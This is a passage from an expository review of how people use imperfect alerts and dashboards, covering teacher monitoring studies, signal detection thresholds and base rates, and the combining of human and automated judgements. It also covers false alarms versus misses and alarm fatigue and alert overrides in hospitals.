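The agreement line did not have a similar effect. Participants who had it never gave the groups with discussion problems significantly lower discussion scores, while those without it did so once. One of these groups quarrelled constantly. Another agreed about everything, which the researchers considered a problem because its members never examined each other's ideas critically. Participants criticised the quarrelling group but praised the agreeable one, which one participant with the display described as "Great, polite and critical". Participants may have read the line correctly but had a different idea of a good discussion from the researchers.

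The follow-up, *Teacher regulation of cognitive activities during student collaboration* (Van Leeuwen, Janssen and colleagues, 2015), was about problems with the content of the work. Forty education students received three excerpts of the same kind. Half of them had a timeline that marked each mention of a key concept in the chat, and a bar chart of how many words each group had written, with a line for the class average. The excerpts contained four problem groups. One discussed the topic well but wrote very little, and another had pasted in text from the sources. The other two covered few of the concepts in their discussions, one because its members kept disagreeing and the other because its members had drifted off the task.

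These displays did not improve detection. Participants gave the lowest score to an average of 2.1 of the four problem groups with the displays and 1.9 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking one group in five at random would find 0.8 on average, so participants found problems by reading the chats and texts.

The displays did make participants more active. Those with the displays sent 5.4 messages per excerpt, compared with 3.3 for those without. When they gave a problem group the lowest score, they also intervened in that group in 59% of cases, compared with 30% for those without the displays. But the share of messages that went to problem groups did not differ significantly between the conditions. Some of the increase may therefore come from a greater general readiness to intervene, which resembles a shift in response bias more than a gain in sensitivity.

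The results most likely differed because some indicators showed the problem more directly than others. A pie chart with one tiny slice shows unequal participation almost directly. A word count needs much more interpretation, and the tall bar for the group that had pasted in its text looked like success. Mentioning a concept also doesn't show that a student understands it.

This explanation is incomplete. The group that had written very little had a short bar, which is a very direct indicator. But a nearly empty page is easy to see without a bar chart, whereas working out each member's share of the typing from the chats is tedious. A display probably helps most when it directly shows a problem that the monitor could not easily have seen otherwise.

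The two experiments also had different participants and problems, which could explain differences in their results. The 2014 experiment alone provides better evidence, because the same people watching the same lessons apparently benefited from the pie charts but not from the agreement line.

The displays' effect on teachers' confidence is less clear than later accounts suggest, because neither experiment measured it. The 2015 paper says only that the extra messages *could* mean that the displays made teachers more confident about acting, and the thesis recommends asking about confidence in future studies. In 2019, van Leeuwen and colleagues looked back on these and other studies and described greater confidence as a common theme.

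For these two experiments that is a guess, and the thesis offers another explanation, that the displays drew attention to the content of the work. When participants in the 2015 experiment explained their scores for discussion, 30% of the comments from those without displays were about social matters, compared with 12% from those with displays. If confidence also rose, it did so without any improvement in detection.

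### Whether teachers use the data

In ordinary teaching, many displays go unopened, whereas participants in an experiment have nothing to do but watch the display. ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, gives teachers a report on each assignment that shows who has finished and uses colours to mark the problems students solved at once, solved with hints or could not solve. *Evaluating the Effects of Assignment Report Usage on Student Outcomes* (Lim, Heffernan and Sales, 2025) found that teachers opened the report for only 54% of nearly 122,000 assignments in the 2023–24 school year. On average, 63% of students completed an assignment if their teacher opened the report, and 31% if not.

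This gap doesn't show that reports help, because conscientious teachers may both open reports and chase up missing work. Teachers also have little reason to open a report on an assignment that hardly any students have done. Lim and colleagues could not force teachers to read reports, so they randomly chose some teachers who were new to the platform and showed them a pop-up message recommending the report. Among the 330 teachers in the main analysis, 75.3% of those who got the message opened their first report, compared with 62.8% of the rest.

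On the next assignment, average completion was 49% in the classes of teachers who got the message and 41% in the others. If the message affected students only by getting more teachers to open the report, the whole difference of 8 percentage points must come from the 12.5% of teachers whose behaviour it changed. The effect in their classes would then be 8 ÷ 0.125, or 64 percentage points. Lim and colleagues consider an effect of about this size unrealistically high. Their 95% confidence interval for it runs from 2 points to far above 100, the largest effect possible.

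The experiment suggests that opening reports raises completion, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence for any effect is also weak, because the result was no longer significant when the researchers analysed individual students instead of averages for each teacher. They found no significant effect on how many students started the assignment or how well they did. An effect on completion alone would make sense, because the report shows directly who has not finished, and a teacher can remind those students without understanding what they find difficult.

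Teachers who follow their students' data may still choose whom to help for other reasons. Jin and colleagues analysed records of 339 students in 14 American classes that used the tutoring program MATHia. Teachers had a dashboard, which also offered some suggestions, and could press a button to record that they had helped a student. They recorded helping students they had helped before in 6.8% of those students' class sessions, compared with 2.6% for other students.

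In terms of odds (the chance of getting help divided by the chance of not getting it), that is a ratio of about 2.7. The ratio falls to 1.32 once the analysis allows for idleness, late starts, class size and stable differences between students and between classes, so earlier help still raised the odds of further help by about a third. Idleness had a larger effect, with a ratio of 2.74. Teachers therefore did respond to disengaged students, but mostly at the time. A student who had been idle in one session was slightly less likely to get help in the next.

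The teachers in the interviews wanted to spread their attention fairly. One teacher thought that a student who had already been helped twice should probably get further help individually after class. Returning to the same students is not necessarily a mistake, however, since they may need more help or ask for it more often. They may also sit where the teacher tends to walk. The reported model does not include the study's own indicator of struggling with a skill, so it can't show how much of the pattern is a sensible response to need. Help in one session also did not predict that a student would learn more new skills in the next.

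The records are also limited. Teachers logged help in only about 4% of class sessions, and the researchers had chosen classes whose teachers used the button relatively often. *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly*, NC State's news release on the study, says the teachers had access to all of the data on their dashboards, but the records do not show whether a teacher checked the dashboard before helping a student.

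Jin and colleagues suggest that dashboards could show which students the teacher has visited least. Teachers would have to interpret this indicator too, because a student with few visits may be neglected or may be doing fine.

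## Setting an alert: thresholds, base rates and false alarms

An alerting display compares cases for the person monitoring the system, but someone still has to decide how unusual a case must be to trigger an alert. Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 pumps, and 10 of them are about to fail. A detector combines each pump's vibration and temperature into a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. Failing pumps score higher on average, but a healthy pump may shake because of a loose bracket, and a failing one may run quietly for a while. The scores of the two groups therefore form overlapping bell curves, as a person's impressions do in signal detection theory. Any threshold will miss some failing pumps, raise false alarms for some healthy ones, or both.

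### Moving the threshold

If the detector catches 90% of the failing pumps and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it will raise 58.5 alerts per plant on average, of which 9 are true and 49.5 are false. An operator who checks a flagged pump will find a real problem only 15% of the time, even though the detector distinguishes failing pumps from sound ones far better (d′ = 2.93) than either monitor in the earlier example.

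The engineers can make the alerts more believable by raising the threshold, which leaves d′ at 2.93. If they let only 1% of sound pumps exceed it, the z-score for the hit rate is 2.93 − 2.33 = 0.60, which corresponds to a hit rate of 73%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failing pumps flagged | 9 of 10 | 7.3 of 10 |
| Sound pumps flagged | 49.5 of 990 | 9.9 of 990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 42% |
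| Failing pumps missed | 1 | 2.7 |
| Silent pumps that are failing | 1 in 940 | 1 in 360 |

Raising the threshold makes alerts nearly three times as trustworthy, but it also makes the absence of an alert less reassuring. A threshold low enough to catch 99% of the failing pumps would also flag 27% of the sound ones, leading to about 270 wasted inspections. Only a better detector, with better sensors or more data per pump, can reduce both missed failures and false alarms at once.

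### The best threshold

Which setting is best depends on how common the problem is and how much each error costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule, which in simplified form is:

β\* = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the base rate, and each cost is how much worse the error is than getting that case right. The threshold β\* is a likelihood ratio. The detector should raise an alert when a score is at least β\* times as likely to come from a failing pump as from a sound one.

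In the plant, (1 − p) / p is 99. If a missed failure and a false alarm cost the same, the evidence must favour failure by 99 to 1 before an alert is worthwhile. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, β\* is 1 and the threshold belongs where the two curves cross. The lower threshold in the table has a β of 1.7, which is ideal if a miss costs about 58 times as much as a false alarm. The higher one has a β of 12.5, which is ideal if a miss costs about 8 times as much.

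Simple counting gives a similar answer. Raising the threshold saves about 40 wasted inspections but lets 1.7 more failures through, so the lower of the two settings is cheaper if a missed failure costs more than about 23 inspections. Estimating these costs is usually the hard part, since a plant may know what an inspection costs but can only guess the cost of a failure that has never happened.

### Rare problems

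The base rate also determines how likely an alert is to be right. If 100 of the 1,000 pumps were failing, the same detector at the lower threshold would raise 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, so 67% would be right, compared with fewer than 2% when only one pump is failing. The detector is equally good at telling failing pumps from healthy ones in both plants. An engineer who tests it on a sample with many faults will greatly overestimate how often its alerts will be right in service if faults are rare there.

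Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that often only a small proportion of warnings are true, even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds. For half of the alerts in the plant to be true, the engineers would have to set a threshold that missed about a third of the failing pumps.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies this reasoning to cars. Cheap, reliable radar was already available, but practical constraints make perfect detection difficult, and collisions are very rare. The probability that a collision is coming once the warning has sounded is therefore what matters to the driver. Suppose a system assesses 10,000 harmless situations for every dangerous one. Even if it never misses a dangerous situation and wrongly warns in only 0.1%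 of the harmless ones, the driver gets ten false warnings for each true one. A specification that lists only hit and false-alarm rates does not show this ratio.

### Two detectors in series

An alert normally goes to a person who can also look at the pump. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treat the software and the person as two detectors in series. The software decides first, and the person then combines that decision with their own evidence, which is also imperfect.

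The ideal way to combine the base rate with an alert is easiest to follow in odds. Before any alert, the odds that a given pump is failing are 1 to 99. A failing pump is 18 times as likely as a sound one to trigger an alert (90% against 5%), so an alert changes the odds to 18 to 99, or 1 to 5.5, which is the same 15% probability as before. Without an alert, the odds fall to 1 to 940.

Now the operator hears a rattle that is 20 times as common in failing pumps as in healthy ones. On a flagged pump, the rattle raises the odds of failure to 20 to 5.5, a 78% chance. On an unflagged pump, it raises them only to 20 to 940, a 2% chance. The operator should therefore use a lower cut-off for reporting a failure after an alert than without one. In this plant, reporting an unflagged pump requires evidence 171 times as strong as reporting a flagged one (940 ÷ 5.5). Meyer and Kuchar note that this ratio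 depends only on how good the detector is. The operator's skill, the base rate and the costs shift both cut-offs by the same factor.

Even ideal combination adds less than one might hope. If the monitor and the detector each have a d′ of 1, the best the pair can achieve is about 1.3. A monitor with a d′ of 1 gains almost nothing from a detector with a d′ of 0.5 (the pair reaches 1.08), and adds almost nothing to one with a d′ of 2 (the pair reaches 2.06). Meyer and Kuchar offer an approximation for other cases:

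d′ of the pair ≈ √(d′ of monitor² + d′ of detector² − 0.3 × d′ of monitor × d′ of detector)

The last term is roughly the loss from reducing the detector's score to a yes-or-no alert. If the detector passed on its full score, the term would disappear and two detectors with a d′ of 1 each would reach a combined d′ of 1.41.

These are upper limits. A person who gives too much weight to a weak detector can do worse than with no detector, and one who gives too little weight to a strong detector can do worse than the detector alone. The risk is greatest when the person and the detector differ widely in skill, because combining them then offers little gain even at best.

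#### A threshold for the pair

Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector the best hit and false-alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not generally the best for the detector and the human monitor together, because their combined performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the monitor's strategy and workload.

In the plant example, suppose an inspection always reveals the truth but the operator has time for only 20. The lower threshold produces about 58 alerts, and 20 picked at random will include 3.1 of the failing pumps on average. At the higher threshold, the operator can inspect all 17 flagged pumps and finds 7.3 failing ones. The operator therefore finds more than twice as many failing pumps at the higher threshold, even though the detector misses more of them. If the operator has time for 47 or more inspections, the lower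 threshold is better.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, take from Sorkin and Woods the stronger conclusion that a person with a detector may outperform the person alone only when the detector's false-alarm rate is relatively low. This is plausible for busy people, who lose time to each false alarm, but it cannot hold for someone with unlimited time and perfect judgement, who could always ignore a useless alert.

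#### When the same cases fool both

The upper limits also assume that the operator's errors are independent of the detector's, which is often untrue. If a loose bracket makes a healthy pump shake, the detector will flag the pump, and an operator who checks the vibration reading will see a high value and agree. The reading seems to confirm the alert, but it comes from the same misleading sensor that the detector used.

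Combining two detectors quickly becomes less useful as their errors become more correlated. For two equally good detectors that share their full scores, the d′ of the pair is √(2 / (1 + r)) times the d′ of one, where r is the correlation between their errors. The gain is 41% when the errors are independent, 15% when the correlation is 0.5, and zero when the errors overlap completely. Sorkin and Woods included partly correlated errors in their model for this reason, and Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that their own estimates are probably too high because they left the correlation out. A monitor who wants to check an alert should therefore look for evidence that the detector did not use. In the plant, the monitor could open the pump's casing or measure its flow.

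### How far people fall short of the ideal

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested how close people come to ideally combining an aid's advice with their own judgement. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in images where the split was 52% to 48%. For half of the test images, an aid named a colour before the image appeared. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each image whether their answer was right. Their own d′ was roughly 2, and the aid's was 3.

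The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average. Combining its answers optimally with their own evidence would have raised it by another 0.69. Their d′ was also 0.29 lower than if each participant had left every decision to whichever was better, themselves or the aid. For most participants the aid was better, so this would have meant copying its answer every time without looking at the dots.

Participants did use two cut-offs, as the theory recommends, but set them only about half as far apart as they should have. Another explanation fits the data equally well: each person might defer to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however clear the image is. Bartlett and McCarley consider this less likely because the share would have to range from none to all across participants, with no typical value.

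The shortfall seen with coloured dots also appears when people judge faces. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people using an aid again came closest to the least efficient strategies tested. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a similar task at different levels of difficulty with aids of different reliability. They were furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they should have relied on it most.

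People can look deceptively competent with poor aids. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable helped people but one that was 60% reliable did not. Yet people used the less reliable aids more efficiently, relative to the ideal. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis on the same question, explains that this is only because the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it.

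However, people do not reliably ignore worthless aids. In earlier experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system, and gave valid warnings too little weight. Both errors make sense if people start with moderate trust in an aid and adjust it too little to match the aid's quality.

In these experiments, about half of the images were orange, and participants saw the evidence for every case and had no other tasks. An operator monitoring 1,000 pumps that rarely fail cannot examine every pump that has no alert. The results are therefore better evidence of how people weigh an alert against evidence in front of them than of whether they will look for evidence themselves.

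### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no alert loses information, because a pump just over the threshold triggers the same alert as one far above it. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed displays that also show how likely a problem is. The simplest version has two thresholds. With both thresholds from the table, the plant would get about 17 red alarms, of which 42% are right, and about 41 amber warnings, of which 4% are right. The operator would still get 58 alerts, but could check the red ones first.

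In the experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, people did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. Graded alerts could help them divide their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their attentional load. The experiment had only four participants, so it was more of a demonstration than a test.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, which took some arithmetic, while a detector checked containers for faults that they had to repair. For half of the participants, the detector gave a single kind of alert, which was right 43% of the time. For the other half, the same alerts were split into red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and amber warnings, which were right 29% of the time.

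When participants could not inspect the containers, those with the single alert acted on about 70% of alerts. Those with graded alerts acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. When participants could inspect a container by clicking a button, both groups made far fewer errors and no longer differed in accuracy. The single-alert group inspected 92% of flagged containers, while the graded group inspected 92% after a warning but only 37% after an alarm. The graded group also completed more orders, with or without inspection. When people can check, then, grading may help mainly by saving time.

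Other results are less favourable. Two of Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments gave some participants a number with each answer to show how strong the aid's evidence was, but they did no better than participants who got only the colour. In a later experiment, reported in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley changed how the aid presented its judgements and again found no effect. Wickens and Colcombe also found no advantage for graded alerts about air traffic, but their levels depended on the distance between aircraft, which is not quite the same as the likelihood of a conflict. A colour with an obvious meaning is probably easier to use than a number such as 2.14, which people have to interpret while judging something else.

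#### More levels or a higher threshold

Three levels of alert might help more than two. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) compared one, two and three levels in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, using the same simulated plant but without the option to inspect. All three detectors raised 68 alerts per 100 containers.

| Levels of alert | Alerts participants acted on |
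|---|---|
| One | 38 of 68 |
| Two | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow |
| Three | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow |

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with three levels and the most with one. The improvement came entirely from fewer unnecessary repairs, as participants did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. The table also shows that they treated yellow almost exactly like "no alert", so three levels may have worked best because they in effect gave participants a simpler detector with a higher threshold.

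Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this by adding a detector that gave only one kind of alert, with its threshold set at the point where amber had begun. It outperformed all the graded versions. In every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and the new detector missed about 7 of these by design, while the version with the low threshold missed only 1. People using the new detector still missed the fewest faults overall because they acted on every alert, while people with the low threshold ignored many true ones.

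Participants lost two points for a miss and two for an unnecessary repair. Because these penalties were equal and participants could not inspect the container, acting on an alert was worthwhile only if alerts were right more than half the time. It was therefore sensible to ignore alerts that were right 43% of the time. The penalties also favoured a higher threshold. In a plant where a miss is 58 times as bad as a wasted inspection, the same operators would have good reason to act on nearly every alert, and the low threshold might work better.

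Zirk and colleagues object that, in practice, few developers will choose a detector designed to miss some faults if they could be held responsible for those misses, even if the people using it would miss fewer. They suggest three levels of alert as a compromise, since the software would still flag nearly every fault and the operator would decide which alerts to ignore.

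## How people respond to alerts that are sometimes wrong

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separates two ways of trusting a detector. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well while the detector is silent. In the plant with 1,000 pumps, an operator complies by inspecting a flagged pump and relies on the detector by leaving the other pumps alone and doing something else. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had hinted at the distinction.

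In theory, false alarms and misses affect people's behavior in different ways. After false alarms, people trust alerts less and respond to them slowly or not at all. Misses make people less sure that all is well when no alert sounds, so they keep checking the raw data and have less attention for their other work. If these effects are separate, an operator whose detector never misses a pump failure would not check the pump data until an alert sounded, however many false alarms there had been.

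### Testing whether the two responses are independent

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball inside a box, and they watched a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Participants had to work out its value from a bar and a needle, then judge whether it was within a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds, such as 5,500 ± 800.

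Half of the 80 trials included a failure. One group had no aid. In the other three groups, a synthetic voice sounded when an aid detected a failure, correctly or not. The two imperfect aids were each right in 60% of trials, and participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
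| False alarms | – | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Participants' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses had the predicted effect. Participants whose aid missed failures responded to its few alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid. They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, which they could do only by watching the gauge. Their joystick control was less accurate, with an average tracking error of 182, measured before any failure or alert in the trial, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none.

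False alarms harmed performance more than the theory predicts. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, and they were worst at telling failures from non-failures. Their tracking error was also high, at 243, though not significantly different from that of the group with misses. They tracked poorly even in trials where nothing was wrong and the aid stayed silent. This aid never missed a failure, so participants had no need to look at the gauge before an alert, but apparently they looked anyway.

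Participants responded slowly, but they agreed with 93% of the true alerts and only 35% of the false ones, so they must have been checking the gauge before answering rather than ignoring the alerts.

The poor tracking may have an explanation other than distrust of the aid's silence. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Participants who expected to judge the gauge in nine trials out of ten may sensibly have read it in advance. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because preparation should have made people faster, but participants may have prepared and then checked the gauge again. With only seven or eight people per group and such an extreme aid, the experiment is better evidence that false alarms can damage reliance than of how much they usually do.

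Eye movements provide similar evidence. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew participants' eyes towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

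### Why false alarms may do more harm

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A person who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees the error at once, but may discover a miss much later or never. People may then conclude that the aid is generally bad, without distinguishing false alarms from misses.

Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, also found that false alarms did more harm than misses in a target-detection task. The difference was smaller when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages, which supports the explanation that false alarms do more harm because they are more conspicuous. That can't be the whole explanation, though. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* notes that false alarms can put people off an aid more than misses do even when the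 two errors are equally conspicuous. In its simulated baggage-screening experiment, participants reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, whether or not the scoring encouraged them to report targets readily.

Wickens and Colcombe's result seems to contradict that of Dixon and colleagues. Student pilots did a tracking task while a detector warned them of aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the detector made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft, and in the next it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. In the second experiment, pilots complied less with the warnings but tracked better.

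The results may be compatible. Wickens and Colcombe lowered the detector's threshold, which caused more false alarms but fewer misses, so pilots could more safely look away from the traffic display. About half of the harmless aircraft triggered an alert, compared with four-fifths of the harmless trials in the gauge experiment. A moderately low threshold may therefore help people with their other work, unless alerts become so frequent that they are the main distraction.

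False alarms also seem to be worse than badly timed alerts. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026), people looked for hazards in videos of road scenes. In the first experiment, where the errors were in timing, an early warning sound helped people detect a hazard about 400 milliseconds sooner, even though the warnings were only 80% reliable. In the second, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings no longer helped at any level of reliability. How often hazards occurred also differed between the experiments, so false alarms may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

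### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated the reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. Reliability here is the share of all cases the aid gets right, whether it sounds or stays silent. They took 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid, from 16 studies, and scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to help at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

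In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis more carefully. They removed studies without a proper unaided comparison, added three others, and used the size of each effect instead of whether it was statistically significant. The line now crossed at 65%, close to the earlier result, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

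Even that interval may make the estimate look more certain than it is. Only two of the 12 remaining studies found that an aid did harm, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. The same research group carried out both, using very similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment.

Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects. In one visual search task, people with an aid that was right 67% of the time did about three standard deviations better than people without it. In the gauge experiment, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid, which was right 60% of the time, did more than two standard deviations worse. The seven-point difference in reliability is unlikely to explain such different results. Part of the reason may be that the people searching had no other task.

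An alerting system's measured reliability also depends on which cases without an alert count as correct. Rein and colleagues examined whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was reliable enough to show to more air traffic controllers. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and below the whole interval if they counted none. Neither choice is obviously right, because a controller learns nothing from the lack of an alert about two aircraft that were never going to meet.

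The pump detector shows the same problem. At the lower threshold it is right about 95% of the time, far above any estimate of the crossing point, yet only 15% of its alerts are true. A detector that never sounded would be right 99% of the time but useless. Therefore, a 70% cut-off from laboratory tasks, where problems are usually common, is a poor guide for systems in which they are rare. Rein and colleagues looked for a cut-off based on the share of alerts that are true, but found no significant relationship between that share and performance.

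### Crying wolf or matching the odds

Operators who see many false alarms tend to respond to alarms more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) gives the usual explanation, that people lose trust in a system when most of its alarms are false.

Medical writers often describe a more automatic response. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) describes its most dangerous form as "conditioned inattention", in which staff who have heard thousands of harmless alarms come to assume the next one is harmless too, without ever deciding to ignore it.

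People may respond to fewer alarms because they have learned how reliable the alarm is, rather than because they have stopped paying attention. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If a quarter of alarms were true, they would respond to roughly a quarter. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

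Matching is a reasonable adjustment but not the best one. Suppose 60% of alarms are true, both kinds of error are equally bad and there is no other evidence. Responding to every alarm is right 60% of the time, while responding to a random 60% of them is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the time. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe the same tendency in other repeated choices, where people divide their choices among the options even though this earns them less. Matching is even worse when a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary check, as in the pump example.

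A drop in the response rate could mean that people are matching the odds that the alarm is right or that they have formed a habit of ignoring it. The two explanations predict different behaviour once the alarm improves. People who match the odds should respond more as soon as they learn of the improvement, whereas a habit should take longer to break and might spread to other alarms that sound similar. Experiments also give people much less time to form such a habit than a few years on a hospital ward would.

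How people respond also depends on whether they can check the alert. Dixon's participants checked the gauge, and most participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's simulated plant inspected the container when they could, although fewer than half of the alerts were true. Both explanations apply best where checking is impossible or takes too long.

### Alarms and alerts in hospitals

Devices in adult intensive care units raise about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and over 80% of alarms need no clinical response, according to earlier research cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) similarly reports that fewer than 23% of alarms are actionable. In a São Paulo survey in *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026),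 69 of 92 nursing staff reported that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response.

An alarm can be accurate and still need no response, as when a patient's heart rate rises above the limit for a few seconds and then falls by itself. The international standard for medical alarms calls an alarm actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a deterioration.

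Medication alerts appear while a user is prescribing or checking a drug, and the user then either changes the order or overrides the alert. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) counted 850,672 medication alerts in one record system during 2023, or about 2,300 a day, and found that users overrode 98% of them.

#### What an override rate leaves out

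A high override rate suggests that the alerts are failing, but it does not show whether the clinicians are failing too. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a large medical centre where reviewers judged 92% of alerts to be clinically insignificant. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts of that quality, so that 80 matter, and doctors at each hospital override 920 alerts, or 92%. Doctors at one hospital might override only the insignificant alerts, while doctors at the other override alerts at random and so dismiss about 74 of the 80 that matter.

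Somebody has to review the cases to tell these hospitals apart, and even then "justified" can mean several things. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) assess separately whether the content of an alert from a clinical decision support system (CDSS) is appropriate and whether the alert is relevant to the patient. A warning that two drugs interact may be correct but irrelevant if the doctor has already ordered the necessary blood tests.

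An alert can also come at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that was meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients but fired after the nurse had completed the suicide assessment. Overriding that alert would be reasonable, even though its subject is serious.

Users' stated reasons for overriding an alert help a little in judging whether it was useful. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 60%. In 650 of those cases, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. If they followed through, the alert worked quite well despite the override. But choosing a reason from a list also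 closes the alert, so some users may have just picked a convenient option.

Override rates can differ widely between groups of patients, which makes the breakdown more informative than the total. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), the alerts warned that a patient had a gene variant affecting how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such drugs before and 4% for the rest. It was 30% for patients with the more severe form of the variant and 39% for those with the milder form.

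These differences would not appear if clinicians had simply stopped reading the alerts. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again, which is sensible for some risks but less so for harm that builds up slowly. Rates also varied greatly by specialty, from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology, which may be partly because some specialties see more patients who already take the drugs.

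Habit may still explain some overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that repeated false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the few alerts that could prevent harm. The records are also imperfect. When researchers checked 65 overrides in the 2023 data against the patients' charts, only 88% matched, because some of the alerts were missing from the charts.

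Hospitals can try to reserve their strongest alerts for the most serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes one hospital's prescription-checking system, which had three levels of alert. The system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the wording or strength of the alert does not explain the whole difference. The system issued more than 52,000 reminders and stopped 517 of the prescriptions that triggered them, and it is unclear what the other reminders achieved.

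### Telling people how often the aid is wrong

People who don't know an aid's error rate have to learn it from experience, and may adopt the aid's bias instead. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people searched for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. In some blocks of images, a target-recognition aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

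The researchers tested the aid at two alert thresholds, keeping its sensitivity (d′ = 2) and accuracy (about 83%) the same. At the stricter threshold, the aid gave false alarms in 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the looser one, it gave false alarms in 24% and missed 10%. Before each block, the researchers told only one of the two groups which threshold was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect. Neither group got feedback on their answers during these blocks.

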